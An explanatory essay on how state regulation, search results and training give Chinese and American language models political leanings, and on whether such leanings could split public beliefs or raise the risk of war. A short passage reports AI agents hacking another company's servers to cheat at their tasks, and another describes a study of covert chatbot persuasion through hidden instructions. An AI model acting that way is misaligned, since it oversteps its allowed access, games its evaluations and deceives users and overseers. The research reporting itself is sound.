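Chinese developers have a legal reason to adjust their models' politics. China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Tech Jacks Solutions explains that they cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those run from abroad, but exempt organisations' internal use. Content must uphold "core socialist values" and not harm the state's image. Before launch, a provider must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet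 regulator, which reportedly runs its own tests. CEIAS reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks that the 2,000-question test described earlier must cover. The test must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern socialist values or discrimination, but only 20 on each of the others, such as endangering someone's health. Assessors sample at least 1,000 of the questions, and an answer counts towards the pass mark only if it is free of all 31 risks.

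The standard also requires developers to sample each source of pre-training data and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes separatism and harm to the national image. A website full of dissident writing would presumably be rejected.

China's rules on refusals may help explain why newer Chinese models tend to endorse official positions instead of refusing to answer. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't comply by making its model refuse everything about China, and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

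Sample test questions, which Colville and colleagues think the standards committee wrote, suggest what the regulator worries about. The question on how to promote democratisation in Taiwan through social media is there as an example of separatism. The only question on biological weapons is about how to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them. A model could do well on questions like these and still help someone make a weapon, though companies may have stricter tests of their own.

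Refusals by Chinese models fit these priorities. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) finds that Chinese models refuse otherwise identical requests more often when the activity concerns China than a foreign or fictional country. They are also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even for peaceful activities in support of the government. A state's fear of crowds would explain this pattern, which ordinary caution about criticism would not.

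The legal force of the standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, is not entirely clear. A catalogue entry classes it as "recommended". But registration is compulsory and the standard is designed to support registration, so ignoring the standard would be risky for a provider. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, questions how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies are competing fiercely.

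American rules on political content are much narrower because they cover only what the federal government buys. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The only "dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which deeply divides Americans, so its standard of neutrality is open to dispute. The order still lets developers keep an ideological judgement in a model if they disclose it, for example by publishing the model's standing instructions.

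*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a budget office memorandum numbered M-26-04, turns the order into contract terms. It exempts national security systems but encourages compliance where practicable. Agencies don't have to apply the terms to free open-source models, but they should check those models before use. For other purchases, they must request the developer's usage policy, technical summary, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask what the developer changed to satisfy a foreign government. The memorandum sets no compulsory test questions or pass mark, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

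A company that fails to register in China can't legally offer its model to the public there. In the United States, a company that breaks these contract terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model, but it can still sell the same model to everyone else. The American order could still influence private users if companies find it cheaper to adjust one model for all customers than to maintain a separate version for the government.

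Neither country's rules explain Qwen's preference in Bladon and Bent's test. The Chinese standard doesn't require a model to side with China in an imaginary dispute with Australia. Baichuan, GLM and Yi come from companies under the same regulator, and none of them clearly favoured China. The preference may be a choice by Alibaba or a side effect of training for something else.

China extended its controls in 2026 with new measures on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* reports that the draft would have required training data aligned with "socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture".

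A government can also get a politically suitable model by adapting one from abroad. Colville and colleagues cite cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local versions of Chinese models censored human rights material or promoted narrower definitions of rights. One Malaysian model, NurAI, runs on DeepSeek V3 and is meant to follow Islamic law. But Chinese-language prompts, or typing errors in some sensitive questions, appear to make it revert to the behaviour DeepSeek originally trained into it. A Russian research firm estimated that organisations in Russia used Chinese models more often than any others. Some states may therefore end up with models that favour another government as well as their own, or instead of it.

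Restrictive laws can influence even models they don't bind. The Oversight Board's testers, who were in Australia, asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write protest flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. When it refused, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch, Osmonbekov reports.

### Search results and planted text

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so state media can also influence their answers through search results. In late 2025, the Washington think tank FDD put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and asked for sources (*AI-Amplified Narratives*, 2026). It counted state-aligned media in 57% of the responses. Al Jazeera alone appeared 52% of the time, so the 57% figure depends heavily on FDD's decision to count the Qatari-funded broadcaster as propaganda.

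The chatbots cited China Daily, which the Communist Party's propaganda department owns, in response to 20% of the questions about Taiwan and China. They cited the Russian outlets Pravda and TASS 20% of the time when asked neutral questions about the war in Ukraine. FDD's explanation is that state media are free, while leading newspapers often charge readers or block AI companies' software. It cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream, which found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. The chatbots' answers were often more balanced than the articles they cited, so a careful reader who followed the links could end up worse informed.

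Search can have the opposite effect in Chinese models. Colville and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking closely followed Beijing's positions when tested without web access. On the company's international website, where it could search, it gave balanced answers to some questions about Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. Other answers began with foreign material, then stopped and gave way to a refusal message, apparently because of a separate filter. Search may therefore make rival models more alike, at least where their governments do not interfere with the results.

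Sources disagree about whether governments plant text for AI systems on purpose. FDD describes the Pravda network as a collection of fraudulent news portals that launder stories from Russian state media. Waight and colleagues believe state influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional. Neither their work nor the Oversight Board's shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

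Counting documents or citations can't show whether a government means to influence chatbots, because flooding the web to persuade human readers leaves much the same traces. The Llama experiment doesn't resolve the question either, because it doesn't show that 6,400 planted pages would matter among billions of others. Intent still affects the outlook, because if governments have influenced models mostly by accident so far, they have an obvious reason to try harder as more people get their news from chatbots.

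### Is the lean growing, and how easily can developers undo it?

Some Chinese models have come to side more with Beijing. Qwen2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, but Colville and colleagues found that the newer Qwen3 refused questions Qwen2.5 had answered. In English, Qwen3 aggressively defended Beijing's actions in Xinjiang, while in Thai and Hindi it cited criticism from human rights groups. They also report that DeepSeek's answers moved closer to the official line after the government adopted its models. But not all Chinese models have moved in this direction. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave an American-sounding answer about Taiwan.

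Removing a model's refusals is easy, but much of its support for a state's positions remains. Ko tested an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which a volunteer had altered so that it would stop refusing requests. It answered every question about 1989, and its score on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's) rose by between 0.21 and 0.34, depending on the script or language. But in both Chinese scripts and in English, it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Four sentences of standing instructions raised the altered model's score much further, to between +0.93 and +0.97. Those instructions replaced one government's position with another's, so the result shows that the model is easy to redirect but doesn't show how to make it neutral.

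Further training can partly remove a model's censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of DeepSeek R1 that independent groups retrained on factual answers to suppressed questions. These versions refused less and kept their reasoning ability. The paper concludes that censorship is a substantial part of R1 but can be partly edited.

Developers who retrain a Chinese model for another purpose may leave its politics in place. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5 while receiving government grants. When Colville and colleagues asked the model in Japanese about Xinjiang, it once replied that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. It acknowledged Japan's occupation of the disputed Senkaku Islands when the question used only their Japanese name, but claimed that the islands had always been China's when the testers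 added the Chinese name.

The most encouraging result comes from distillation, but it is narrow. CTGT's distilled model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* explains that CTGT started from GPT-OSS, an American model, and that the result behaved like its base. Commenters pointed out that the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. CTGT built the model for financial reasoning, so the experiment mainly shows that an American model can learn finance from DeepSeek without learning its politics.

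Older research found that distillation can pass on censorship. Ko cites *R1dacted* (2025), in which Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's censorship transferred to models distilled from it. The paper also studies how different ways of adding censored examples affect the transfer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a much higher rate of censorship in R1 models distilled onto Qwen, a Chinese base model, than it found in the full R1. Distillation probably removes the politics only when the new model starts without them and the developer keeps them out of the training data.

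A government with access to a foreign open-weight model can also use these methods to add its own bias. National differences are therefore easy to create and remove, and they probably last mainly because laws require them or developers don't bother to change them. Albergotti points out that if developers can easily strip out censorship, they can also strip out other safeguards, including those against hacking.

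## Would rival models split the facts people share?

A model's national lean may be easy to create, but it adds to global risk only if it changes what people believe. The fear is that Chinese and American users will learn about the world from models that repeat their own side's account, until they no longer agree on what has happened and their governments struggle to act together in an emergency. This could happen only if people rely on models for political facts, mostly use models from their own bloc, and believe the answers, and if those answers conflict on facts that matter.

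### Do people get political facts from chatbots?

Many people use chatbots, but few depend on them for news. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used a generative AI product in the first quarter of the year. ChatGPT alone has over a billion monthly users (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). But an international survey in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that only 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call them their main news source.

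People who get news from AI models tend to follow the news closely, so they have other accounts to compare. But the youngest age group is about three times as likely as the oldest to get news this way, so reliance will probably grow.

A third of these users ask chatbots whether a news source is reliable, a use that ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low. This use could matter more than the headline figures suggest, because a model that told readers a newspaper critical of the government was unreliable could lead them to distrust everything in it.

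Any particular political subject rarely comes up in conversations with chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. For some of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After five weeks, only a third of these users had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the platform, and the share reached 60% by the end of the study. They had chosen basic income partly because it fits easily into everyday talk about jobs and money. Taiwan's legal status would presumably come up less often.

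### Whose models do people use?

In late 2025, DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Its use was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, and low in North America and Europe. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and 89% looks high for a country with several other popular chatbots. But most of those are also Chinese, so a lower figure for DeepSeek would not necessarily mean that more people in China use foreign models.

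Much of this pattern comes from access, although it looks a little like a map of political blocs. American services face restrictions in several of these countries, and DeepSeek's chatbot is free. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds that DeepSeek was often the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Some users may therefore get Beijing's account of Taiwan because of the phone they bought.

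Price has a similar effect on companies. Chinese open-weight models typically cost 60% to 90% less to run than flagship American ones, according to figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter in Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. *China's cheap AI flood* cautions that OpenRouter's customers are mostly independent developers and small startups. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that observers were wrong to expect censorship to hold these models back abroad. Sarah Cook, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites a count of 9.5 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models between October and November 2025. Developers had built about 2,800 other models on them, including a Brazilian legal research service and a chatbot for Ugandan languages.

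American companies also use Chinese models heavily. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and the delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. People are unlikely to encounter a model's claims about political subjects such as Xinjiang in these uses.

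The congressional report behind these accounts, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China, raises a more serious worry. It points out that developers can rename an open-weight model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. People could then receive the other bloc's version of events without knowing it.

Users are therefore fairly well separated inside China, but much less so elsewhere. In most other countries, people use whatever model is cheap, good or already on their phone, so its nationality is a poor guide to their politics.

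### Do the models disagree about facts that matter?

The audits found factual disagreement mainly on subjects Beijing polices, but some of those subjects would matter in a crisis. Cook describes tests of DeepSeek by Estonia's foreign intelligence service. When asked about atrocities in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022, DeepSeek referred vaguely to international concerns and added that China had consistently supported peace. When asked whether Chinese technology was safe, it gave official-sounding assurances and left out documented hacking by groups linked to China.

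Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* reports the service's conclusion that DeepSeek gives China a chance to spread a distorted view of the world among Western publics. An intelligence service in a NATO country has its own reasons to say so, and these examples involve omission more than falsehood. But a government choosing a supplier for its phone network would need the facts that DeepSeek left out.

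The split also runs between languages, since American models too describe Beijing more favorably in Chinese. Zuckerman, in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, adds that the effect extends to Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. The split between languages would remain even if everyone switched to American models.

### Do users believe what the models tell them?

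In experiments, people who discuss politics with a chatbot change their minds by a surprising amount. The largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

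The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's morals. But the instructions to supply facts also made the models less accurate: 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate under these instructions, compared with 78% under others. Inventing information did not seem to help, since a Llama model told to do so was no more persuasive. A model that favours a state could probably persuade people with true facts, provided it chose them carefully.

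Other experiments support this. In a *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, short chats with AI moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the American effect was nearly four points out of 100 after about six minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further. In a follow-up, this advantage disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length.

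An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that Lin's participants had volunteered and knew they were in an experiment. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests how much this matters. Over eight weeks, the hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary). A single open conversation, which some participants had at the end, moved it by 0.36. If the participants had voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about one, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

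Low exposure explains only part of this gap. If the hidden arguments had no effect on the 40% of users who never saw them, the effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Passing remarks apparently persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

A politically aligned model is somewhere in between. The user has usually asked it a question, but its answer may not argue very hard for a view. The closest test is a smaller experiment on the same platform, in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some got a favourable account of social media and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Slanted answers therefore probably persuade people who ask about a topic, and the main limit on their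 influence is that few people ask.

Knowing where a model comes from seems to give people little protection against being persuaded by it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. It was GPT-4o in both cases. People initially trusted the "Chinese" chatbot's intentions less, but it changed their minds just as much. The topics were government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, so the result may not hold when a chatbot presented as Chinese defends China's claim to Taiwan.

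More specific warnings do help. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of mistaken beliefs about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. They argued back more but still changed their minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports some protection from a short general warning before the conversation.

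None of these experiments compared ordinary users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT. A direct test would randomly assign people in a country where both are available to use one or the other for a year, then ask both groups what happened in Bucha.

### What do models add to existing divisions?

People in rival states disagreed about world events long before chatbots existed. The congressional inquiry into Chinese AI is a subject of such disagreement. The House Homeland Security Committee presents it as a response to a security threat like the one from Huawei's network equipment. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who call the inquiry an attempt to slow the adoption of Chinese models by a country afraid of losing its technological dominance. Both sides agree that the lawmakers asked DoorDash for documents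 but disagree about why, and people would have written both accounts without help from AI.

Inside China, a censored chatbot adds fairly little to the split, because its users already have censored search engines and newspapers. The main loss is that they miss what an uncensored chatbot could have told them. The same model could make more difference in countries where few people read Chinese state media. CEPA reports traces of Chinese controls in models' answers in Thai, Hindi, Malay and Indonesian, among other languages. A model that people already use for homework can answer in all of these languages, without the separate staff and readers that a state newspaper would need in each.

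Chatbots also change how people encounter a state's account. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message written by the same model. People using a renamed version of Qwen may also have no idea where its account came from, whereas readers of China Daily can find out who owns it. The Reuters Institute's figures imply that fewer than half of those who use chatbots for news regularly click through to the sources.

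So models probably add most to the split where they show people a state's version of events that they would not otherwise have seen, and least where the state already controls the news.

### Could chatbots bring beliefs together?

Some writers expect chatbots to make people agree more. According to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*, the journalist Dylan Matthews calls language models an "epistemically converging" technology, one that brings people's pictures of reality closer together after social media pulled them apart. The philosopher Dan Williams builds on this idea, arguing that social media rewards division and negativity, while AI companies design their models to give accurate, balanced answers in line with expert opinion. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his description of the models as a "technocratising force" that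 returns influence to experts. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* has similarly argued that models favour moderate views, though the blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (From Arse to Elbow, 2026) objects that he offers no evidence for his premise that social media is populist.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment gives this view some support. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' consensus, and both Democrats and Republicans moved towards it. Among participants who weren't warned about bias, 34% of those who had strongly held a mistaken belief abandoned it completely. Velez and colleagues also cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. DiGiuseppe and Robison's result shows that a model can bring people of different parties closer to expert opinion, but a model answering ordinary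 questions without such an instruction might not argue for the consensus.

The evidence also comes from a single country, where supporters of both parties talked to the same model. A Chinese model and an American one would probably both explain correctly why a trade deficit does not shrink a country's wealth, so users in both countries would move closer to agreement on that subject. But a Chinese model could lead its users to agree on Beijing's account of Xinjiang. Matthews and Williams could then be right about disagreement within each country even as the two countries moved further apart on a few politically important subjects.

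Models used across borders might reduce even that gap by letting people hear the other side. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people spent ten minutes talking to GPT-4o as it played a typical member of the political group they opposed. Afterwards, their beliefs about that group's views on environmental policy were more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and they felt 4.3 points warmer towards the group on a 100-point scale. Those who corrected their beliefs most also tended to warm most.

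An American could use a Chinese model in the same way, to learn how Beijing justifies its claim to Taiwan. But the participants knew whose views they were hearing, and someone who mistakes the official Chinese account for a neutral one may become less accurate. Translation is a more dependable benefit. A third of people who use chatbots for news cite it as a reason, and it lets them read foreign journalism directly instead of relying on a model's summary.

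Agreement also has drawbacks. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that groups need varied perspectives and ways of reasoning to be creative and solve problems together. This is a good reason to want people to interpret events differently, but it gives little reason to want disagreement about whether those events happened.

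### An AI accident, described twice

Two incidents in 2026 suggest how an international AI accident might begin. Zuckerman reports that over the summer, agents built by OpenAI hacked into servers at Hugging Face, another AI company, after determining that data there might help them cheat at their tasks. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

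Suppose that an American security company hires out an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model. While testing one bank's defences, the agent spreads beyond that bank and disrupts payments in a dozen countries. An American chatbot might emphasise that the Chinese developer released a powerful model with weak safeguards, while a Chinese chatbot might emphasise that an American company ran the agent carelessly. Both accounts could be true, and their readers would still blame different countries.

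Much of the response could go ahead anyway.

| Step | What both sides need to agree on | Must they agree on who was at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Which flaw it exploits and which machines it has reached | No |
| Warn other countries | How to recognise it on a network | No, though fear of blame may delay the warning |
| Keep the public calm | What has stopped working and what people should do | No |
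| Prevent a repeat | Whether the safeguards failed or someone removed them | Partly |
| Compensate victims | Who built the agent, who ran it and what each did | Yes |

The most urgent steps depend on technical facts that engineers can check for themselves in logs and in copies of the agent's software. A bank in Shanghai and a bank in Chicago can close the same security hole even if their customers believe different stories about how the agent got in. The public in both countries can also get the same advice, such as not to withdraw all their cash, without anyone naming a culprit.

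Rival accounts could do more harm if one side's models denied or played down the accident itself. DeepSeek has omitted documented hacking, which suggests this is possible, at least when the facts embarrass China. In the first hours, a chatbot with web search would also depend on the reports it could find, so a government that controlled those reports could keep the accident out of the chatbot's answers. Customers who had not heard of the problem would keep using the affected systems, and smaller banks might take longer to disconnect them.

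The slower steps are more vulnerable. To prevent a repeat, the two governments would have to work out whether better safeguards, stricter rules for operators or both would have stopped the agent. By then, each public might have spent weeks asking chatbots who was responsible and getting its own side's answer, which would make it politically risky for either government to accept part of the blame. A joint team of engineers could still establish the cause if both governments gave it the logs, but the governments could agree on such a team more easily before an accident than after.

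## Would they make war between states more likely?

When two publics blame each other for an AI accident, their governments can find it awkward to compromise, but resentment between states rarely leads to war. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, describes one way it could. In its account, governments restrict the data that crosses their borders, developers train models on what remains, and the models repeat each country's biases about its rivals. People who rely on these "antagonistic" models then trust the other side less and become less willing to cooperate with it. The think tank warns that biased outputs in military command could set off an unintended escalation unless humans keep rigorous control.

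The argument is conceptual, with no tests of models. It probably overstates the role of data, since Alibaba's Qwen showed a clear preference for China in Bladon and Bent's English tests only after post-training. But the danger, if there is one, doesn't depend on where a bias comes from. The step from mistrust to war is the doubtful one, and political scientists were studying it long before chatbots existed.

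### Why hostile states usually settle

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so there is almost always some way to divide what they are fighting over that both would prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that a good explanation of war has to show why the two sides failed to find such a division. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

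The general version sets the value of the stake at 1 and calls state A's chance of beating state B *p*. The costs of war, in the same units, are *c*A for A and *c*B for B. A expects to get *p* − *c*A from fighting and will refuse anything less. B expects 1 − *p* − *c*B, so it will let A have any share up to *p* + *c*B. The bargaining range between these limits is as wide as the two costs combined. If both sides put A's chance at 0.55 and war costs each of them 0.1, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.65 is better for both than war.

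The range can disappear when the two sides disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.7, it demands at least 0.6. If B puts its own chance at 0.6, it expects 0.5 from war and will leave A at most 0.5, so no share satisfies both. In general, no settlement exists when the two estimates add up to more than 1 and the excess is greater than the combined cost of war. Here the estimates add up to 1.3, so the excess is 0.3, while the combined cost is 0.2.

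| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Cost of war to each | A demands at least | B leaves A at most | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |

Fearon gives several reasons why two governments might disagree about their chances in a war. Leaders may believe nationalist rhetoric about their soldiers' courage, military analysts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, or each side may know things about its forces that the other doesn't. Models that favour their own country could plausibly add to the rhetoric, and perhaps skew the analysis too. But the audits of Chinese and American models covered matters such as Taiwan's status and the events of 1989, not who would win a war, so they don't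 show whether the models' answers to that question differ.

Secret information matters most in Fearon's account of war. A state could in principle avoid a pointless war by revealing its strength, but its rival can't trust what it says because states have a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal. The political leanings of chatbots don't change that incentive.

Models could also narrow the range without changing anyone's estimate of victory. The costs in the formula are relative to the value of the stake, so someone who comes to regard an island as sacred will count the same number of deaths as a smaller cost. If the cost to each side in the first row of the table fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the range would shrink to between 0.50 and 0.60. It would still exist, and dislike of the other side cannot close it completely unless people come to value the fighting itself.

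The formula also assumes that the two sides can divide the stake. Fearon thinks they usually can, if necessary by adding money or concessions on other issues. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. But he points out that nationalism made it much harder for leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to trade territory, because their people objected. The Qwen model that answered a question about Taiwan's cuisine by calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China was repeating the kind of claim that makes such trades difficult. This seems the most plausible way for models to affect the bargaining, since they are more likely to convince people that their government must concede nothing than to convince generals that they would win.

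### Can rivals learn from each other's confidence?

A rival's confidence is evidence about who would win, and a sensible leader should take it into account. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. Someone who considers only their own roll should agree to play with a 4 or more.

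But Alice can work out that Bob will agree only if he also has at least a 4. If she has a 4 herself, she can at best tie, so she should refuse, and so should Bob. The same reasoning then rules out playing with a 5, because the other player will agree only with a 5 or a 6. Two players with a 6 would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody plays, however good their roll.

States that reasoned like this would treat an opponent's willingness to fight as a sign that they had overrated themselves, and would settle. The result holds even for leaders who make certain mistakes, such as taking information at face value. But Fey and Ramsay assume that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that either side can choose a settlement procedure instead. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) argues that the result relies on two implausible assumptions, and that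 enough optimism does produce war if either is relaxed. The criticism seems fair, because a country facing an invasion can't stop it by asking for talks.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) find that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. One overconfident state may still be enough to start one.

In the dice game, Alice benefits from Bob's willingness to play only if she takes it seriously. Similarly, if a politically aligned model tells officials that a rival's confidence is empty propaganda, they lose some of the information that should have made them cautious. A small effect works in the other direction, because officials can question the rival's chatbots, many of which are free to download, and learn what its citizens probably hear. That may help officials judge the public mood in the rival country,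 but not whether its missiles work.

### Misperception and ideological distance

The political scientist Robert Jervis described how two states that both want only security can frighten each other into an arms race. Each assumes its own weapons are obviously defensive and takes the other's as a sign of aggression, and every response seems to confirm the original fear. Models that favour their own country could reinforce these assumptions. Chupilkin found that GPT-5 and Claude were more sceptical of a policy when China backed it, so they might lead an American official to undervalue a conciliatory Chinese proposal.

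Fearon accepts that such spirals can cause arms races but doesn't think they explain war by themselves. If neither side wants to fight, something must also have stopped them from explaining themselves and making a deal. Biased models would do the most harm if they made each side's explanations harder for the other to believe.

Haas argues in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789-1989* that leaders see other states as more threatening the more their ideologies differ. The book covers cases from the wars of the French Revolution to the Cold War and proposes three mechanisms. Leaders worry that a rival ideology's success abroad will encourage their opponents at home, they expect to come into conflict with ideological enemies eventually, and they are more likely to misunderstand what those enemies say.

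The worry about opponents at home applies fairly well to chatbots. A foreign model can spread a rival's political ideas to millions of people without a party or newspaper, and a nervous government might treat that as interference even if the developer only wanted customers. Beijing already keeps unapproved models from the public, and members of the US Congress have called for limits on Chinese ones. But the two governments had different ideologies long before chatbots existed, so models can at most widen an existing divide.

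Ideology also seems to affect how ordinary people view foreign governments. *The Ideological Peace* (2026) combines four survey experiments in two countries with data on military disputes between states. Respondents on both the left and the right saw foreign governments that shared their ideology as less threatening and were less willing to support sanctions or force against them. If models trained in rival states pushed their users towards different political outlooks, this sympathy might weaken.

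Even so, ideological distance doesn't determine whom states fight. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, Haas (2021) argues that whether such enemies join forces against a shared military threat depends partly on how vulnerable each government is to ideological change at home and partly on the nature of their differences. Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a pact in 1939 but were allies two years later, though neither had changed its ideology.

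The evidence on culture doesn't support the idea that models with shared values would make states more peaceful. *Identity and Conflict* (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2006) recorded whether each pair of states had a militarised dispute in each year after the Second World War. Pairs from the same civilisation had one in 1.21% of cases, compared with 0.40% for pairs from different civilisations.

Much of that gap could arise because neighbours often share a culture and also have more to quarrel about. After controlling for distance, trade, democracy, military alliances and other factors, Gartzke and Gleditsch found that states that shared a religion tended to have fewer disputes, but those that shared a language or ethnic group tended to have more. The odds of a dispute were almost one and a half times as high for pairs of states that shared all three as for pairs that shared none. The study's example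 of a conflict within Chinese civilisation is the one between China and Taiwan.

States that voted alike in the United Nations, however, were less likely to have disputes. This suggests that agreement on political issues matters more than a common culture, though good relations may also lead states to vote alike. If political agreement does matter more, the finding that Chinese and American models resemble each other on private morality is less reassuring than it sounds, and their disagreement over Taiwan is more important.

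Disputes were also about twice as likely between two states when one's main language was the other's second language. A slant that appears mainly in one language, such as DeepSeek's pro-Kremlin slant in Russian, could therefore reach the minorities that neighbouring states already quarrel over.

### What hostile radio did

None of this shows that hostile content changes how people behave towards another nation. The best field evidence comes from radio, because terrain blocks the signal in some villages but not in others nearby, for reasons that have little to do with politics. *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2011) studied Croatian villages near the Serbian border, where Serbs and Croats fought between 1991 and 1995. Serbian public radio is meant for Serbs and promotes Serbian nationalism, but Croats can easily understand it. The researchers took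 a portable receiver to 139 villages and picked up at least one of its stations in 16 of them.

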